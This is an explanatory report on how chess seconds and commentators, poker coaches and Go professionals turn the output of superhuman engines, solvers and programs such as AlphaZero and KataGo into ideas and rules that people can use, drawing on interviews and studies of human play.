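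Very small details can decide whether a queen sacrifice works. A contributor to Lichess gives two versions of a position in which White captures a knight and lets Black take the white queen. White is better if one black pawn has moved a single square, and Black is much better if it has not. Every strong player knows about queen sacrifices, but few would notice that this one depends on the pawn.

Soltis is right about the list of features, since a student who reads that AlphaZero attacks the king learns nothing new. Any new material is in the annotated games, where Sadler explains why the attack was worth giving up a pawn for in one position and not in another. Lai described what a network can do in principle, which does not prove that AlphaZero's judgement is better than a grandmaster's in each of these positions, but AlphaZero's results make it likely that its judgement is often better.

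### Did players adopt the ideas?

In June 2019 Carlsen said that he had become "a very different player in terms of style", and credited AlphaZero and the Russian grandmaster Daniil Dubov. Nielsen, Carlsen's second, describes a game from that month in which Carlsen gave up a pawn and pushed his rook's pawn three times in a row, up to Shakhriyar Mamedyarov's king, where it shut Mamedyarov's bishop into the corner. Nielsen calls Mamedyarov's position strategically lost, although the game ended in a draw.

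A few striking games are weak evidence of adoption, especially since Carlsen had already played this way in 2007. *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (2020) mentions that top players were making such pawn advances more often, but only as an anecdotal impression.

Julio González-Díaz and Ignacio Palacios-Huerta looked for firmer evidence in "AlphaZero Ideas", whose abstract is reprinted in economist Tyler Cowen's Marginal Revolution post *AlphaZero Ideas* (2022). They studied the world's top players and treated AlphaZero's arrival as an outside shock. No player had chosen when it would arrive, so a shift towards its ideas soon afterwards would suggest that AlphaZero had caused the shift. They conclude that "at least" the player with the highest classical rating in history, Carlsen, learned and adopted new ideas from AlphaZero, and that others may have done so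 too.

The positive finding therefore covers only one person, but *Diversifying AI* (2023) cites the study as evidence that AlphaZero has influenced the style of professional chess players in general. The timing also can't separate AlphaZero's effect from that of other changes in those years, such as Dubov's influence and the publication of *Game Changer* in January 2019. Some of what looks like learning from AlphaZero may have been learning from Sadler and Regan.

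Cowen accepts that AlphaZero brought some new ideas, including that pushing the rook's pawn is often better than people had thought, but he thinks they had quite a small effect on the quality of play. He estimates that finding more good players through the internet did far more for chess, and that even improved endgame practice with ordinary engines would do more than AlphaZero's ideas. He also doubts that those ideas explain much of Carlsen's unbeaten 2019. These are his guesses, and he has no measurements to support them.

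Bilalić and colleagues (2024), in *Computers and chess masters*, measured the quality of play in more than 11.6 million decisions by elite players. They examined the spread of powerful home computers and the internet in the late 1990s and of neural-network engines in the late 2010s. They found that the rate of human improvement mirrored the advances in AI, though some of that improvement may come from memorised engine moves.

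## Who interprets engines in professional chess, and for whom?

Seconds interpret engines for a single player, commentators for people watching a game live, and authors and streamers for people who look at it afterwards. They may all start from the same engine output, but an explanation that suits one audience can be useless to another.

### What a second adds

Players may not consult an engine during a game, so their seconds must give them its findings in a form they can remember. The Polish grandmaster Grzegorz Gajewski led the team that helped Gukesh win the world title from Ding Liren in Singapore in 2024. Shah (2024) interviewed him about a day later in *Grzegorz Gajewski shares insights on Gukesh's World Championship victory*. Gajewski stayed with Gukesh while the rest of the team worked in Spain, seven hours behind. They finished their analysis around the time he woke up, so he could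 go through it and ask for changes before the game. Gukesh also played about 300 fast online games that year against another grandmaster, Jan-Krzysztof Duda, which helped him get used to deciding with little time left.

Much of what a second adds is knowledge of the opponent. An engine can list the sound replies to a move, but it can't identify which of them will tempt a particular player. In the seventh game, Gukesh surprised Ding with a quiet rook move found by his second Vincent Keymer. Ding, playing Black, had several sensible replies and captured a pawn. Gukesh reached a winning position but let Ding escape with a draw. Gajewski explained that Ding likes to force matters, but because he said so only after the match, his comment doesn't prove that the team had predicted the capture.

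Sindarov's team made a similar guess before the sixth game in 2026. Sindarov had just won, and a player in that position would naturally choose a solid opening. According to The New Indian Express' *World Chess Championship*, his team thought Gukesh's team might expect that, so they prepared a sharp one instead.

Such work can lose its value quickly. After Carlsen's match against Sergey Karjakin, Nielsen told Schulz (2016) in *Inside Team Carlsen* that most of the team's openings with White had been "one game ideas", meant to surprise Karjakin, and would have no lasting influence on chess.

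Gajewski tries to teach ideas that last. He told Shah that moves change all the time, but "the concepts are permanent". In one such concept, White advances a pawn one square so that Black's bishop on the long diagonal has nothing to attack. Gajewski had discussed it with Gukesh in connection with the Ruy Lopez opening, and an opponent then used it against Gukesh in a tournament. Gukesh used it himself in a different opening, the French Defence, in the 13th game against Ding. This is a small example of transfer, a learner's improvement on new cases, although Gajewski did not say that the idea came from an engine.

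### When preparation outruns understanding

An engine can analyse thousands of positions, but no player can memorise enough moves to cover everything an opponent might do. Gajewski estimated that Black had eight reasonable replies to one of Gukesh's prepared moves in the 11th game, and about eight more after White's next move. At that rate, there are 64 positions after two replies, 512 after three and more than 4,000 after four.

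Ding thought for almost an hour and chose a reply that the team had not fully anticipated. Gukesh answered immediately. Gajewski said this was the moment to stop and think for 40 minutes, because the position was already becoming unpleasant. Gukesh won anyway after Ding ran short of time and made mistakes of his own.

Gukesh was less lucky in the next game, which he lost. According to Gajewski, Gukesh's position after the opening was fine, and he only needed to bring his queen and rooks to the centre. But he was not used to this pawn structure and did not grasp its details. He rerouted a knight, which looked like an improvement, but the knight had been guarding an important central square. This was the game in which a commentator complained of the "terrible" disconnect between preparation and understanding.

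Errors can also come much later, because a player who leaves the prepared moves uses up time. In the fifth game in 2026, Gukesh did not expect Sindarov's opening and could not recall his notes. He thought the position was equal but blundered on move 31 while short of time, according to Hindustan Times' *D Gukesh rues costly error after Sindarov picks up win*. In the sixth game, he had used almost 95 minutes by move 20, then made three weak moves between moves 21 and 23.

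A better-prepared player does not always win. *Gukesh out-prepares Sindarov as third game ends in draw* (The Pioneer, 2026) reports that Sindarov admitted Gukesh had out-prepared him in that game. Preparation can also include the reasons for the moves. In the fourth game in 2024, Gukesh knew why one knight move was more accurate than two alternatives, and he drew easily.

These cases show how preparation can fail, but Anicker's only evidence that such errors are frequent is the commentator's remark. Some players now deliberately choose slightly inferior moves to get away from engine analysis early. Anicker thinks this probably explains why Bilalić and colleagues found that elite play had become less precise in the last few years. That explanation is plausible but untested.

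One remedy is to work out the reasons at the board. Carlsen told Hindustan Times that he once spent 45 to 50 minutes on a game in his 2021 title match even though he had prepared all of it. He was looking for improvements and trying to understand the position completely, and he hoped his opponent would think he was unprepared.

Another remedy is to train without engines. Sindarov's coach, Roman Vidonyak, told Shah (2026), in *Javokhir Sindarov's secret weapon*, that in nine training camps they had worked at the board for eight hours a day without a computer. Vidonyak compares himself to a football team's athletic trainer, and thinks most top grandmasters are wrong to have only an opening trainer. He has an interest in saying so, but his method addresses the problem Gajewski described.

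### The idea that AlphaZero never played

Nielsen's team once found an idea by guessing what else AlphaZero might rate highly, though Sadler thought the guess was wrong. He told The Gradient that this human ability to make a connection "where there was none" was very impressive, but he did not say which idea the team had found.

Nielsen describes a game in which someone could have reasoned this way. In Zagreb in 2019, Carlsen had to decide where to castle against Levon Aronian. In this position, White had always castled on the right, where the king was safe by traditional standards. Carlsen castled on the left, into open space. His king now had four squares available, while Aronian's had two. *Game Changer* had reported that AlphaZero's kings tended to have more squares available, and Nielsen wrote that AlphaZero "might approve".

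The conclusion does not follow from the statistics, because the free squares around AlphaZero's king may have been a by-product of moves it chose for other reasons. Nielsen claimed only that the move was interesting and led to a more complex game, not that it was better than the usual one. Aronian defended well and drew.

When a second (an assistant who helps a player prepare) looks for an idea in AlphaZero's play, the idea has to be playable, which Stockfish can check, and it should take the opponent into unfamiliar positions. Whether AlphaZero would have chosen it matters only to someone trying to explain AlphaZero.

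Carlsen also used ideas that AlphaZero had actually played. Later that year, against Maxim Matlakov, he followed one of AlphaZero's games until Matlakov put his queen on a different square on move 13. Carlsen kept to AlphaZero's plan of giving up a pawn for long-term pressure. Nielsen criticises one of his later moves as the right plan badly executed, after which Black was objectively fine. But Matlakov was short of time and went wrong, and Carlsen won. Carlsen could still use the plan once he could no longer follow AlphaZero's moves, which Gukesh could not do in his 12th game against Ding.

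### Commentators and the bar

Before live video, the few people who followed elite chess mostly read about important games weeks later in magazines, with notes by a master. The 2013 World Championship was one of the first to reach a wide audience with professional live commentary. Anicker traces how commentary changed after that, using 271 hours of transcripts (2.2 million words) from five world championships and six Candidates tournaments, the events that select the challenger. Anicker searched the transcripts for words such as "engine", "computer" and "human", examined which words usually appeared with them, and then read the key passages closely.

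In 2013 the commentators worked without engines, although engines were already far stronger than the commentators. They said they wanted to give the human perspective, and suggested that viewers could understand the players better by switching off their own computers. If a broadcast shows the best move, viewers tend to care only about whether the player finds it. But without an engine, distinguished masters sometimes misjudged positions that anyone with a computer at home could assess correctly.

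The 2014 championship introduced a bar next to the board that shows the engine's estimate of which side is ahead and by how much, without showing viewers or commentators the move it recommends. This compromise has since become standard. When a player makes a mistake, the bar may swing sharply.

Anicker treats the commentator and the evaluation bar as a single hybrid speaker, the "commentator-bar". The bar shows a reliable evaluation without reasons, and the commentator explains that evaluation but no longer decides it. Commentators usually look at the bar first when they assess a position, and they retract or soften their claims if the bar shows otherwise.

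This makes rationalisation easy. A commentator who sees the evaluation bar jump looks for a reason that fits. The reason may well be correct, but viewers can't tell whether the commentator would have reached the same verdict without the engine. In the sixth game in 2026, the former top player Judit Polgar named Sindarov's rook sacrifice on air moments before he played it, but Hindustan Times does not say whether she had found it unaided.

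The grandmaster who writes the blog Next Level Chess finds it sad when commentators drop an idea because "the engine hates it". The grandmaster proposes showing the evaluation bar only for the position in the game, not for the variations (possible continuations) that commentators try out. Alternatively, only one commentator could use an engine. Either change would let viewers hear some opinions that the bar had not influenced.

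Anicker also sees the engine's authority in how commentators praise moves that it doesn't rate highly. They called such moves good "practically speaking" 24 times and "from a human point of view" five times, which Anicker takes as a sign that people no longer count as authorities on which moves are good. But 29 phrases, or about one every nine hours, are limited evidence for that conclusion. Even "the engine says" or "the computer says" appears only 158 times, about once every 100 minutes. Commentators may mention the engine rarely because everyone can see the evaluation bar. The transcripts also start long after engines had overtaken people, so they can't show whether "practically speaking" was less common before.

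Even a correct engine evaluation can mislead viewers about a game between two people. In *Automated Chess Commentary's Sorry State And Possible Improvements*, the programmer Bram Cohen complains that an engine may rate an exciting position as a dead draw. He suggests a program that uses data from human games to estimate the chances of a win, draw or loss, given the position, the players' ratings and their remaining time. The last game of the 2024 match shows why such a program is needed. The position was so level that Gajewski went to dinner, expecting a draw and a tiebreak the next day. Ding then blundered, and within minutes Gukesh was world champion.

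### Storytellers and authors

Engines have also let people who are not especially strong players present chess games. According to Anicker, their main skill is turning engine analysis into a dramatic story, and the engine makes up for what they do not understand about chess. It can find the moment when a game turned, even if neither player noticed. Lichess presented the drawn tenth game of the 2026 match as a missed chance for Gukesh, who could have gained his largest advantage of the match.

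These presenters have helped bring chess to people who could never have followed a printed list of moves. Explaining games can also pay better than playing them. During the 2024 Candidates tournament, one elite player said he "would not play" if he could not make videos about his games afterwards. Anicker's account of the storytellers comes from following chess online, not from the transcripts, where most commentators held chess titles. The study does not measure how often their explanations are right.

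Authors have more time and can compare many games. Sadler told ChessBase India that he noticed patterns even in the first ten AlphaZero games DeepMind released, and that he could explain them "in a normal way, without needing to give variations". A reader who wants to improve can use such a pattern in many positions. A world championship player needs the variations too, because one inaccurate move in a sharp opening may lose the game.

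### What people can still add

Anicker divides the relationship between people and machines into four phases:

1. The machine is too weak to be of much use.
2. People who use the machine do better than people who don't. Chess reached this phase in the 1980s and 1990s.
3. The machine is stronger overall, but people can still improve on its work. In chess, this phase began in 1997, when IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov. Engines calculated better, while people were often better at long-term planning.
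4. Human intervention can no longer improve the machine's performance. Anicker dates this phase from the arrival of neural networks such as AlphaZero.

Gajewski found some of his best opening ideas by disagreeing with early engines' analysis. Chessify, a company that sells engine analysis, quotes him as saying that he was usually wrong but was right in one or two cases out of ten. Keymer said in 2023 that players could no longer correct engines. A former challenger for the world title said in 2024 that ten years earlier, with a laptop and his own knowledge, he would have faced a supercomputer without fear, but that now he was not sure he could add anything to one.

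This testimony comes from people who know engines well, but a match between an engine alone and the same engine with a grandmaster's help would be better evidence. The fourth phase also concerns only the objective quality of moves. Keymer thought that nobody could correct an engine, but he still found the rook move that troubled Ding.

In the last phase, people also use engines to judge players. Chess websites and broadcasts now report a player's "accuracy", which measures how closely their moves match those the engine rates highest. When critics called the 2024 match poor, Gajewski replied that its accuracy had been very high.

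The study has clear limits. Anicker is its only author, so the argument depends on one person's reading of selected passages. The commentary without a bar is 14 hours from a single event. All the transcripts come from elite tournaments, so we can learn little from them about how coaches and club players use engines. Anicker claims only that chess is a useful place to look for patterns, not that it is typical of other fields.

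### Why other fields may differ

Anicker thinks parts of medicine and mathematics may also reach the fourth phase, but doubts that people would keep such a prominent place in fields valued mainly for their results. Chess audiences care about the players partly because the players care about winning, and people may keep their place in sport, art and religion for the same reason.

Chess also has clear rules, unlimited training data from self-play, and a rating system that leaves no doubt about who is stronger. Machines may take longer to dominate fields without these features, and people there can dispute a machine's superiority for longer.

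The argument about audiences explains why commentators still have work, but not why seconds do, since players hire seconds to get results. Players need them largely because the rules forbid engines during a game, so they have to memorise what they learn from the engine beforehand. A doctor can consult a model while treating a patient, so there is less reason to have someone prepare its advice for the doctor to memorise. Chess authors write for people who want to understand the game, and a scientist may likewise want to understand an answer even when the machine is right.

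## How do poker coaches turn a solver's output into rules a player can use?

Poker coaches work with solvers, programs that compute near-unbeatable strategies. A chess second can give a player the engine's best move to memorise, but a solver's output often contains no single best move. For one pair of cards, it may recommend betting 60% of the time and checking (declining to bet) the other 40%. The coach has to explain why the answer is a mixture, then find a simpler strategy that a person can play.

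In Texas hold'em, the most popular form of poker, each player holds two private cards. The dealer lays out up to five shared cards face up, first three at once (the flop), then one more (the turn), then a last one (the river). The players bet before the flop and after each of these stages. A player facing a bet can fold (give up the pot), call (match the bet) or raise (increase it). Players can't see an opponent's cards, so they consider the opponent's range, which is all the hands the opponent might hold and how likely each one is.

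### Why the best play is a mixture

A lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare uses a much smaller game. Rose and Colin have put $100 into a pot. Rose looks at one card from a full deck, and she wins if it is a spade and loses otherwise. She can bet $100 or check, and if she bets, Colin can call or fold.

If Rose bets only her spades, Colin should always fold, and she wins the $100 a quarter of the time, or $25 on average. If she bets every card, Colin should always call, and she loses $25 on average. She does best by betting all 13 spades and the equivalent of 6.5 other cards, so that a third of her bets are bluffs. She then averages $37.50 whether Colin calls or folds.

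It doesn't matter which losing cards she bluffs with. She could bluff with each of the 39 losing cards one time in six, or always with six particular hearts and half the time with a seventh. If a solver's output has her bluffing with the four of hearts 17% of the time, that is one of many equally good answers. *On self-play computation of equilibrium in poker* (2018) reports that simple versions of the usual algorithm pick one of these answers more or less at random.

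If Colin also calls half the time, neither of them can gain by changing strategy alone. Game theorists call this a Nash equilibrium, and poker players call it GTO, for "game theory optimal".

### How often to bluff and how often to call

The same reasoning works for any pot P and bet B. If the defender continues with frequency c, a bluff wins P when the defender folds and loses B when the defender calls. Its average profit is

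(1 − c)P − cB

If this is positive, the bettor can profit by bluffing with every losing hand. The defender prevents that by continuing just often enough to bring it down to zero:

c = P / (P + B)

For the bettor, let b be the share of bets that are bluffs. A defender who calls wins P + B against a bluff and loses B against a strong hand. Calling breaks even when b(P + B) = (1 − b)B, which gives

b = B / (P + 2B)

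| Size of bet | Defender continues | Bluffs as a share of bets |
|---|---|---|
| Half the pot | 67% | 25% |
| The pot | 50% | 33% |
| Twice the pot | 33% | 40% |

The formulas hold for two players in the last round of betting. They assume that the bettor's bluffs always lose if called and would have won nothing without the bet, and that the bettor's other hands always win. They also assume that the defender never raises and holds a hand that beats only bluffs. They ignore the casino's fee and how a player's own cards change the odds of what the opponent holds. On the flop, a bluff can still improve into the best hand, so the formulas give only a rough starting point.

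### How a solver finds its answer

Full hold'em is too complicated for this kind of algebra. Most solvers instead build on counterfactual regret minimisation, in which a program plays against itself and tracks how much better other actions would have done. *A Survey on Game Theory Optimal Poker* (2024) illustrates regret with a choice between two actions, A and B. If a player picks A when B would have earned $1 more, the regret for not picking B is $1.

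The program adds up these regrets over many rounds. In each new round, it chooses actions in proportion to their positive totals (Tammelin, 2014, *Solving Large Imperfect Information Games Using CFR+*). If the totals for a hand are 6 for raising, 2 for calling and −3 for folding, the program raises 75% of the time, calls 25% and never folds. Its simulated opponent then adjusts to the frequent raising, which lowers the regret for not raising, and the mixture shifts again. The strategy in any one round may be poor, but the average over all rounds approaches an equilibrium. According to *Deep Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (2018), the guaranteed error shrinks with the square root of the number of rounds, so halving the error takes four times as many rounds, although in practice the method is much faster. The guarantee covers two-player games in which one player wins what the other loses.

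A player would learn no more from a complete record of the solver's regrets than from a log of a chess engine's search, so coaches look for reasons for the solver's strategy in the game itself.

Bowling, Burch and colleagues used a faster version of the algorithm to essentially solve two-player hold'em with fixed bet sizes (*Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved*, 2017). That took 900 years of processor time, according to *Analysis and Optimization of Deep Counterfactual Value Networks* (2018), which puts the no-limit game, where players choose their own bet sizes, at about 10^164 states. Users of commercial solvers therefore have to simplify the game. According to PokerSkill's *Poker solver*, they supply the range of hands each player starts with, the number of chips each player has, and the few bet sizes allowed. The solver calculates a strategy for those ranges, so the strategy may not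 suit a real opponent who starts with different hands.

Two programs built by researchers showed how strong these methods could be. In January 2017, Libratus beat four leading professionals over 120,000 hands, according to The Ritz Herald's *Are AI Solvers Breaking the Online Poker Market?* It played one opponent at a time and needed a supercomputer. In 2019, Pluribus beat five professionals at the same table, although the guarantee that holds for two players does not extend to six. Noam Brown, one of its creators, called this "a superhuman performance" in Scientific American's *Humans Fold*. The Pluribus team did not release its code, so players have learned mostly from commercial solvers, which run on ordinary computers.

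### From 184 flops to one rule

Players have to learn from solvers before they play. The World Series of Poker banned electronic assistance and coaching during play after a controversy over a laptop at the 2024 final table, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *WSOP makes rule changes following last year’s Main Event controversy*. There are 1,755 strategically different flops, too many to memorise, so coaches look for patterns across them.

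Poker Academy's *Aggregated Reports*, written by a company that sells such software, works through one example. The author used to study one flop at a time and ended up with "a page of numbers and no rule". In the example, two players have 9 big blinds in the pot and 46 left each (the big blind is a forced bet that serves as the unit of account). The coach's work has four steps:

1. Solve the same situation on many flops. Over 184 of them, weighted by how often they occur, the player who acts first checks 37.9% of the time and bets 30% of the pot 30.8% of the time. Three other bet sizes make up the rest.
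2. Sort the flops by a visible feature and see whether the strategy changes. When all three cards share a suit, checking rises to 53.9% and the 30% bet almost disappears, at 4.9%.
3. Put the change into words. Poker Academy's rule for these flops is "Slow down, size down."
4. Measure what a simple strategy costs.

For the last step, the software makes the player take the same action on every flop:

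| Action on all 184 flops | Average loss per hand, in big blinds |
|---|---|
| Always check | 0.00 |
| Always bet 30% of the pot | 0.01 |
| Always bet 60% | 0.06 |
| Always bet 120% | 0.25 |

Always checking loses nothing to two decimal places, even though the solver checks only 38% of the time. The rule about suits therefore gains a player almost nothing here against the solver's fixed opponent, despite the striking change in frequencies. A player would gain far more from learning not to bet 120% of the pot every time.

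The averages also don't show why the solver slows down. A coach might add that an opponent could already have five cards of one suit, which makes betting a good pair riskier. That explanation fits the averages, but testing it would require more data, such as separate averages for hands with and without a card of that suit.

*Creating a Flop Game Plan*, by the coaching group Nachos Poker, first compares how much value various simplified strategies lose. It then sorts flops into only six categories, since players won't remember finer exceptions. Measuring first seems better because it keeps students from memorising distinctions that add no value.

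Broad rules can still go badly wrong. In *What You Don't Get About Board Texture* (2023), professional player and coach Phil Galfond discusses the rule that a player who has checked and faces a bet should raise with strong made hands and with draws (hands that need one more card). On a flop of king, ten and six with two cards of the same suit, about 4% of the player's range is strong made hands and 22% is draws. On a flop of ace, six and four in three different suits, the figures are 5.5% and 6%. The rule includes the right kinds of hand but doesn't account for how many of each there are, so a player who raised with all of them would have a draw 85% of the time on the first flop and 52% on the second.

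### What a rule costs when the opponent adapts

Poker Academy warns that the losses it calculates are lower bounds, because the opponent in the calculation never adjusts to the player's strategy. A human opponent who noticed that a player always checks would take advantage of it.

Wang, Beardsell and colleagues (2026), in *Solver-Guided Reasoning for Mixed-Equilibrium Strategies*, measured the worst case for a different set of rules. They trained a decision tree on more than 250 million solver decisions and limited it to five features at each branch so that a person could read it. In two complete river endgames, they computed how much the players could gain on average by switching to a perfect counter-strategy. The readable trees gave up about 0.35% of the pot, and trees without the five-feature limit gave up about 0.14%. The commercial solver that supplied the training decisions is itself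 accurate only to within 0.3% of the pot. The endgame trees were tested on the same two endgames they were trained on, so the result shows how little a compact strategy can lose but not how well it would carry over to other situations.

The researchers also tested whether rules from the tree transfer to new hands, with eight language model configurations as the students. Each rule contrasts two hands that the solver plays differently in the same situation. On a flop of eight, six and five, for example, ten-nine and jack-four both need a seven for a straight. The solver folds the jack-four but never the ten-nine, which would make the highest possible straight. A student who knows only that both hands need a seven will fold the ten-nine too.

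With such rules, the models' average error in predicting how often the solver takes each action fell from 21 percentage points to 10. When the models received the solver's raw numbers without a rule, the error rose to 26. This supports the coaches' view that more output doesn't necessarily improve understanding, but results from language models may not apply to people. Some features in the tree are also the solver's own estimates of what a hand is worth, which a player at the table would have to guess.

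### Reading too much into the numbers

Steve Zolotow, a professional gambler, warns in Card Player's *Myths and Misconceptions About Game Theory And Poker Solvers* against trusting the second decimal place of a solver's values. A solver may value one line of play at +4.21 big blinds and a quite different one at +4.22, and some students try to learn why the second is better. But if the solver is accurate to 0.3% of the pot, its values in a 9-blind pot can be off by up to 0.03 big blinds, three times the difference between the two lines.

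Frequencies also mislead players who read them as a measure of how good each action is. At equilibrium, a player mixes only between actions of equal value, since otherwise the player would gain by always choosing the better one. If a solver bets one size 98% of the time with some hand and another size 2%, both sizes are worth the same with that hand, and the 98% comes from the need to balance the whole range.

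When a solver mixes actions with a hand, a player can always choose one of them at no cost, as long as the opponent does not adjust. Mobius Poker Coaching's *The Case For Range C-Bets* argues that trying to mix can lose money. On some flops the solver always bets most hands and mixes betting and checking with the rest. A player who tries to copy this will sometimes check a hand that should always bet, which loses money against any opponent. Betting every hand avoids that mistake, but a strong opponent will notice and call and raise more often.

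### Equilibrium play against real opponents

Zolotow's main objection to copying a solver is that it passes up profit. Suppose the pot is $100 and an opponent who bets $50 on the river is bluffing half the time instead of a quarter. Each call with a hand that beats only bluffs earns

0.5 × $150 − 0.5 × $50 = $50

A player who calls the recommended 67% of the time averages about $33, and one who always calls averages $50.

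By contrast, Doug Polk, a leading specialist in two-player poker, told Tapscott in *Flop Decisions With Doug Polk, Jeremy Ausmus, and Zhuang Ruan* that he doesn't change his approach for different opponents because "game theory is the correct answer". An equilibrium strategy needs no information about the opponent, and players usually have little. Someone who bluffs the correct 25% of the time still has about an 11% chance of showing at least four bluffs in eight called bets. An opponent who notices a player adjusting to their bluffs may also stop bluffing. If only 10% of their bets are bluffs, each call loses $30 on average. The former professional Igor Kurganov says in Scientific American's *Professional Poker Players Know the Optimal Strategy but Don’t Always Use It* that a player who adjusts to exploit a mistake becomes exploitable too.

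In *Don't Play Like a Solver (But Think Like a Solver)*, Galfond argues that nobody can play the equilibrium. He points out that a solver may bet small 90% of the time when the turn is a five and large 20% of the time when it is a six, although the two cards look much alike to a person. A bet on the flop may also make sense only if the player follows it up correctly on every later card. He advises players to learn the solver's reasons, play a simplified strategy, and use the attention this saves to watch opponents. In *Simplify Your Strategy* (2023), he accepts the small theoretical loss from using a single bet size, because two sizes in each of three rounds already create eight sequences of bets to keep balanced.

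Galfond claims that most winnings come from exploiting mistakes, though he gives no figures. He still tells players to study with solvers, because they need to know the equilibrium strategy to recognise deviations from it, so the disagreement is narrower than it sounds. How far a player should depart from the equilibrium depends mostly on how weak the opponents are and how much the player knows about them.

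Professionals interviewed in 2026 describe combining theory with adjustments to particular opponents. Brock Wilson, who had just won two major tournament series in a row, says in Pokerati's *Inside Brock Wilson’s Back-to-Back PokerGO Run* (2026) that he practises one situation repeatedly before moving on, and that 20 or 30 minutes a day is worthwhile. He also studies people, and has noticed that some players bet to avoid facing a hard decision themselves, rather than as a bluff or because they are strong. Luke Johnson, a coach, starts from theory against professionals and looks for exploits later, but departs from it immediately against recreational players. He says in Pokerati's *The Next Evolution of Poker Training* (2026), a promotional article for his new employer, that players often don't know when to follow the solver.

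Spectators now face the same difficulty. *WSOP Names GTO Wizard Official Poker Training Partner for 2026 Series* (Thomas, 2026) reports that broadcasts of the 2026 World Series of Poker show an "Optimal Play" graphic during important hands, which indicates whether a player chose the action the solver prefers. Like the evaluation bar in chess, the graphic doesn't explain its verdict, and the verdict is less certain in poker. A player who goes against it may have blundered, chosen the less frequent of two actions the solver rates about equally, or spotted a weakness in an opponent that the solver didn't account for.

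## What have Go professionals learned from programs that give no reasons?

Go professionals mostly have to turn a program's output into rules themselves, while poker players can pay a coach to do this with a solver's output. Go professionals used to learn by playing one another and reviewing the games together. According to 세계일보's *프로기사 연구 모임 시들… ‘AI 스승’에 대국 공부*, a Korean newspaper report from March 2026, that culture faded as players turned to programs, and one long-established study group lost the basis for its activities.

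*A decade after AlphaGo AI trained Go players are all thinking alike* (Griffin, 2026) reprints Michelle Kim's February 2026 MIT Technology Review article about how AI has changed the way Go players think. South Korean professionals mostly use KataGo, a free program. For any position, it marks its preferred move with a blue spot, gives each side's chance of winning, and estimates who will own each point on the board. In *go lives*, the Go teacher Nate Morse told Lantz it was a great innovation that KataGo counts points, because people judge a game that way too. Players can also look through the variations KataGo considers, but it never explains why one move is better than another.

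One old principle in Go was not to invade a corner early, because the invader gains a small, safe territory while the opponent gets a wall of stones facing the rest of the board. Programs often invade early anyway, and professionals now do the same. Park Jeong-sang, a South Korean commentator, says that moves once considered common sense have disappeared from play.

### How much the moves improved

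Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, used KataGo to rate more than 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. They looked only at the first 60 moves of each game, where players seemed to learn most from programs. They defined the quality of a move as

100 − (win chance after KataGo's choice − win chance after the player's move)

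If KataGo gives a player a 55% chance after its own choice and 52% after the player's, the move scores 97.

The quality of professionals' moves hardly changed for 66 years, then rose sharply after 2016 and 2017, when AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol and strong programs became available to everyone. On average, each move improved a player's chance of winning by about 0.6 percentage points more than before. Over the 30 moves that each player makes in this part of the game, that adds up to about 18 percentage points against an opponent who has not improved.

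*How Does AI Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2021) found a gain of similar size in 25,033 games from 2015 to 2019, using 30 moves from each. It compared play before and after February 2017, when professionals first got access to a strong program, Leela (a Go program with the same name as the chess engine). Before then, a professional's move was on average 2.47 percentage points worse than the program's choice. Afterwards, the gap shrank by 0.756 points, or about 31%. The gain came mainly from avoiding bad moves. Players made 0.15 to 0.50 fewer errors per game, counting moves at least ten points worse than the program's choice, and their worst mistake was four to seven points smaller.

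Both teams used a program to judge players who had been studying with programs, so a player who picked up a program's mistaken preferences would seem to improve. But KataGo is so much stronger than any professional that most of the improvement is probably real.

### Did new moves cause the improvement?

Shin and colleagues also measured how early each game became new. They found the first move that made its sequence different from every earlier game in their database, and subtracted that move's number from 60, so a game that became new at move 10 scores 50. The score tends to fall over time, because players take longer to reach a new sequence as past games accumulate, but it jumped after the programs arrived.

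The title of the study suggests that the new moves made play better. The regression results give the following averages, in points of quality, relative to an ordinary move before the programs arrived:

| Period | First new move of a game | All other moves |
|---|---|---|
| Before superhuman programs | −0.61 | 0 |
| After | +0.50 | +0.60 |

Professionals' new moves used to be about 0.6 points worse than their other moves, and now they are only about 0.1 points worse.

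The first new move in a game also accounts directly for very little of the overall improvement. It is only one of up to 60 moves, so its extra gain of half a point adds less than 0.01 to the average. If novelty caused the improvement, it must have done so indirectly, perhaps by leading to positions that players handled better. Shin and colleagues leave open whether it was a cause.

### Memorised moves

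Perhaps professionals simply memorised the programs' moves. Shin and colleagues tested this in several ways:

- About 40% of the human moves matched KataGo's choice. When the researchers removed these, the quality of the remaining moves still rose.
- By move 21, 99% of games had reached a sequence that nobody had played before. Quality also rose between moves 21 and 50, where players could hardly have memorised an answer for the exact position.
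- When an opponent departed from the program's best moves, players' replies were better than they used to be.
- The researchers added 600,000 moves from games between programs to the database, dated just before the programs' arrival. If players had been copying these games, their moves would no longer have counted as new, but the jump in novelty hardly changed.

These tests make it unlikely that players only recited whole openings, but they are weaker evidence against memorising parts of openings. A position can be new as a whole while one corner follows a sequence that both players have memorised. A move that differs from KataGo's first choice may be its second choice, which a player could also have memorised.

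### Fewer ways to start

Much Go knowledge comes in such pieces. Games usually begin in the corners, where two edges of the board help to enclose territory. Over centuries, players worked out joseki, standard sequences of moves in one corner that leave both sides about equally well off.

In *The dual edges of AI*, Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025) tracked these patterns in nearly 70,000 professional games from 2003 to 2021. They defined a pattern as the first eight alternating moves in a quarter of the board, and again compared play before and after February 2017.

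| Measure | Before | After, at its highest |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the leading new pattern | about 0% | 18.7% |
| Share of the four commonest patterns | 8–13% | 37% |
| Sum of all squared shares | about 0.005 | about 0.05 |

The last row is a standard measure of concentration. If every pattern in use were equally common, 0.005 would correspond to 200 patterns and 0.05 to 20. Players also spent less time on these patterns and more on the later stages of the game, which they cannot prepare in the same way. By a program's estimate of each side's chances, the new patterns were better balanced than the old ones.

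This is compatible with the finding that games become new earlier than before, because the two studies measured different things. A board has four corners, so a player who knows only five patterns can fill them in 5^4 = 625 ways, even before counting the order of play. Professionals can therefore use fewer patterns and still reach unfamiliar positions quickly.

Some players regret the loss of variety. Ke Jie, a Chinese champion who lost to a later version of AlphaGo in 2017, called the repeated openings "very tiring and painful to watch". Lee Sedol, who retired in 2019, says he learned Go as an art, and that copying moves from an answer key is no longer art. But the loss of variety has been measured only in the first moves in a corner. According to the MIT Technology Review article, the contest has moved to the middle of the game, where there are too many possibilities to memorise.

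### Who learned most

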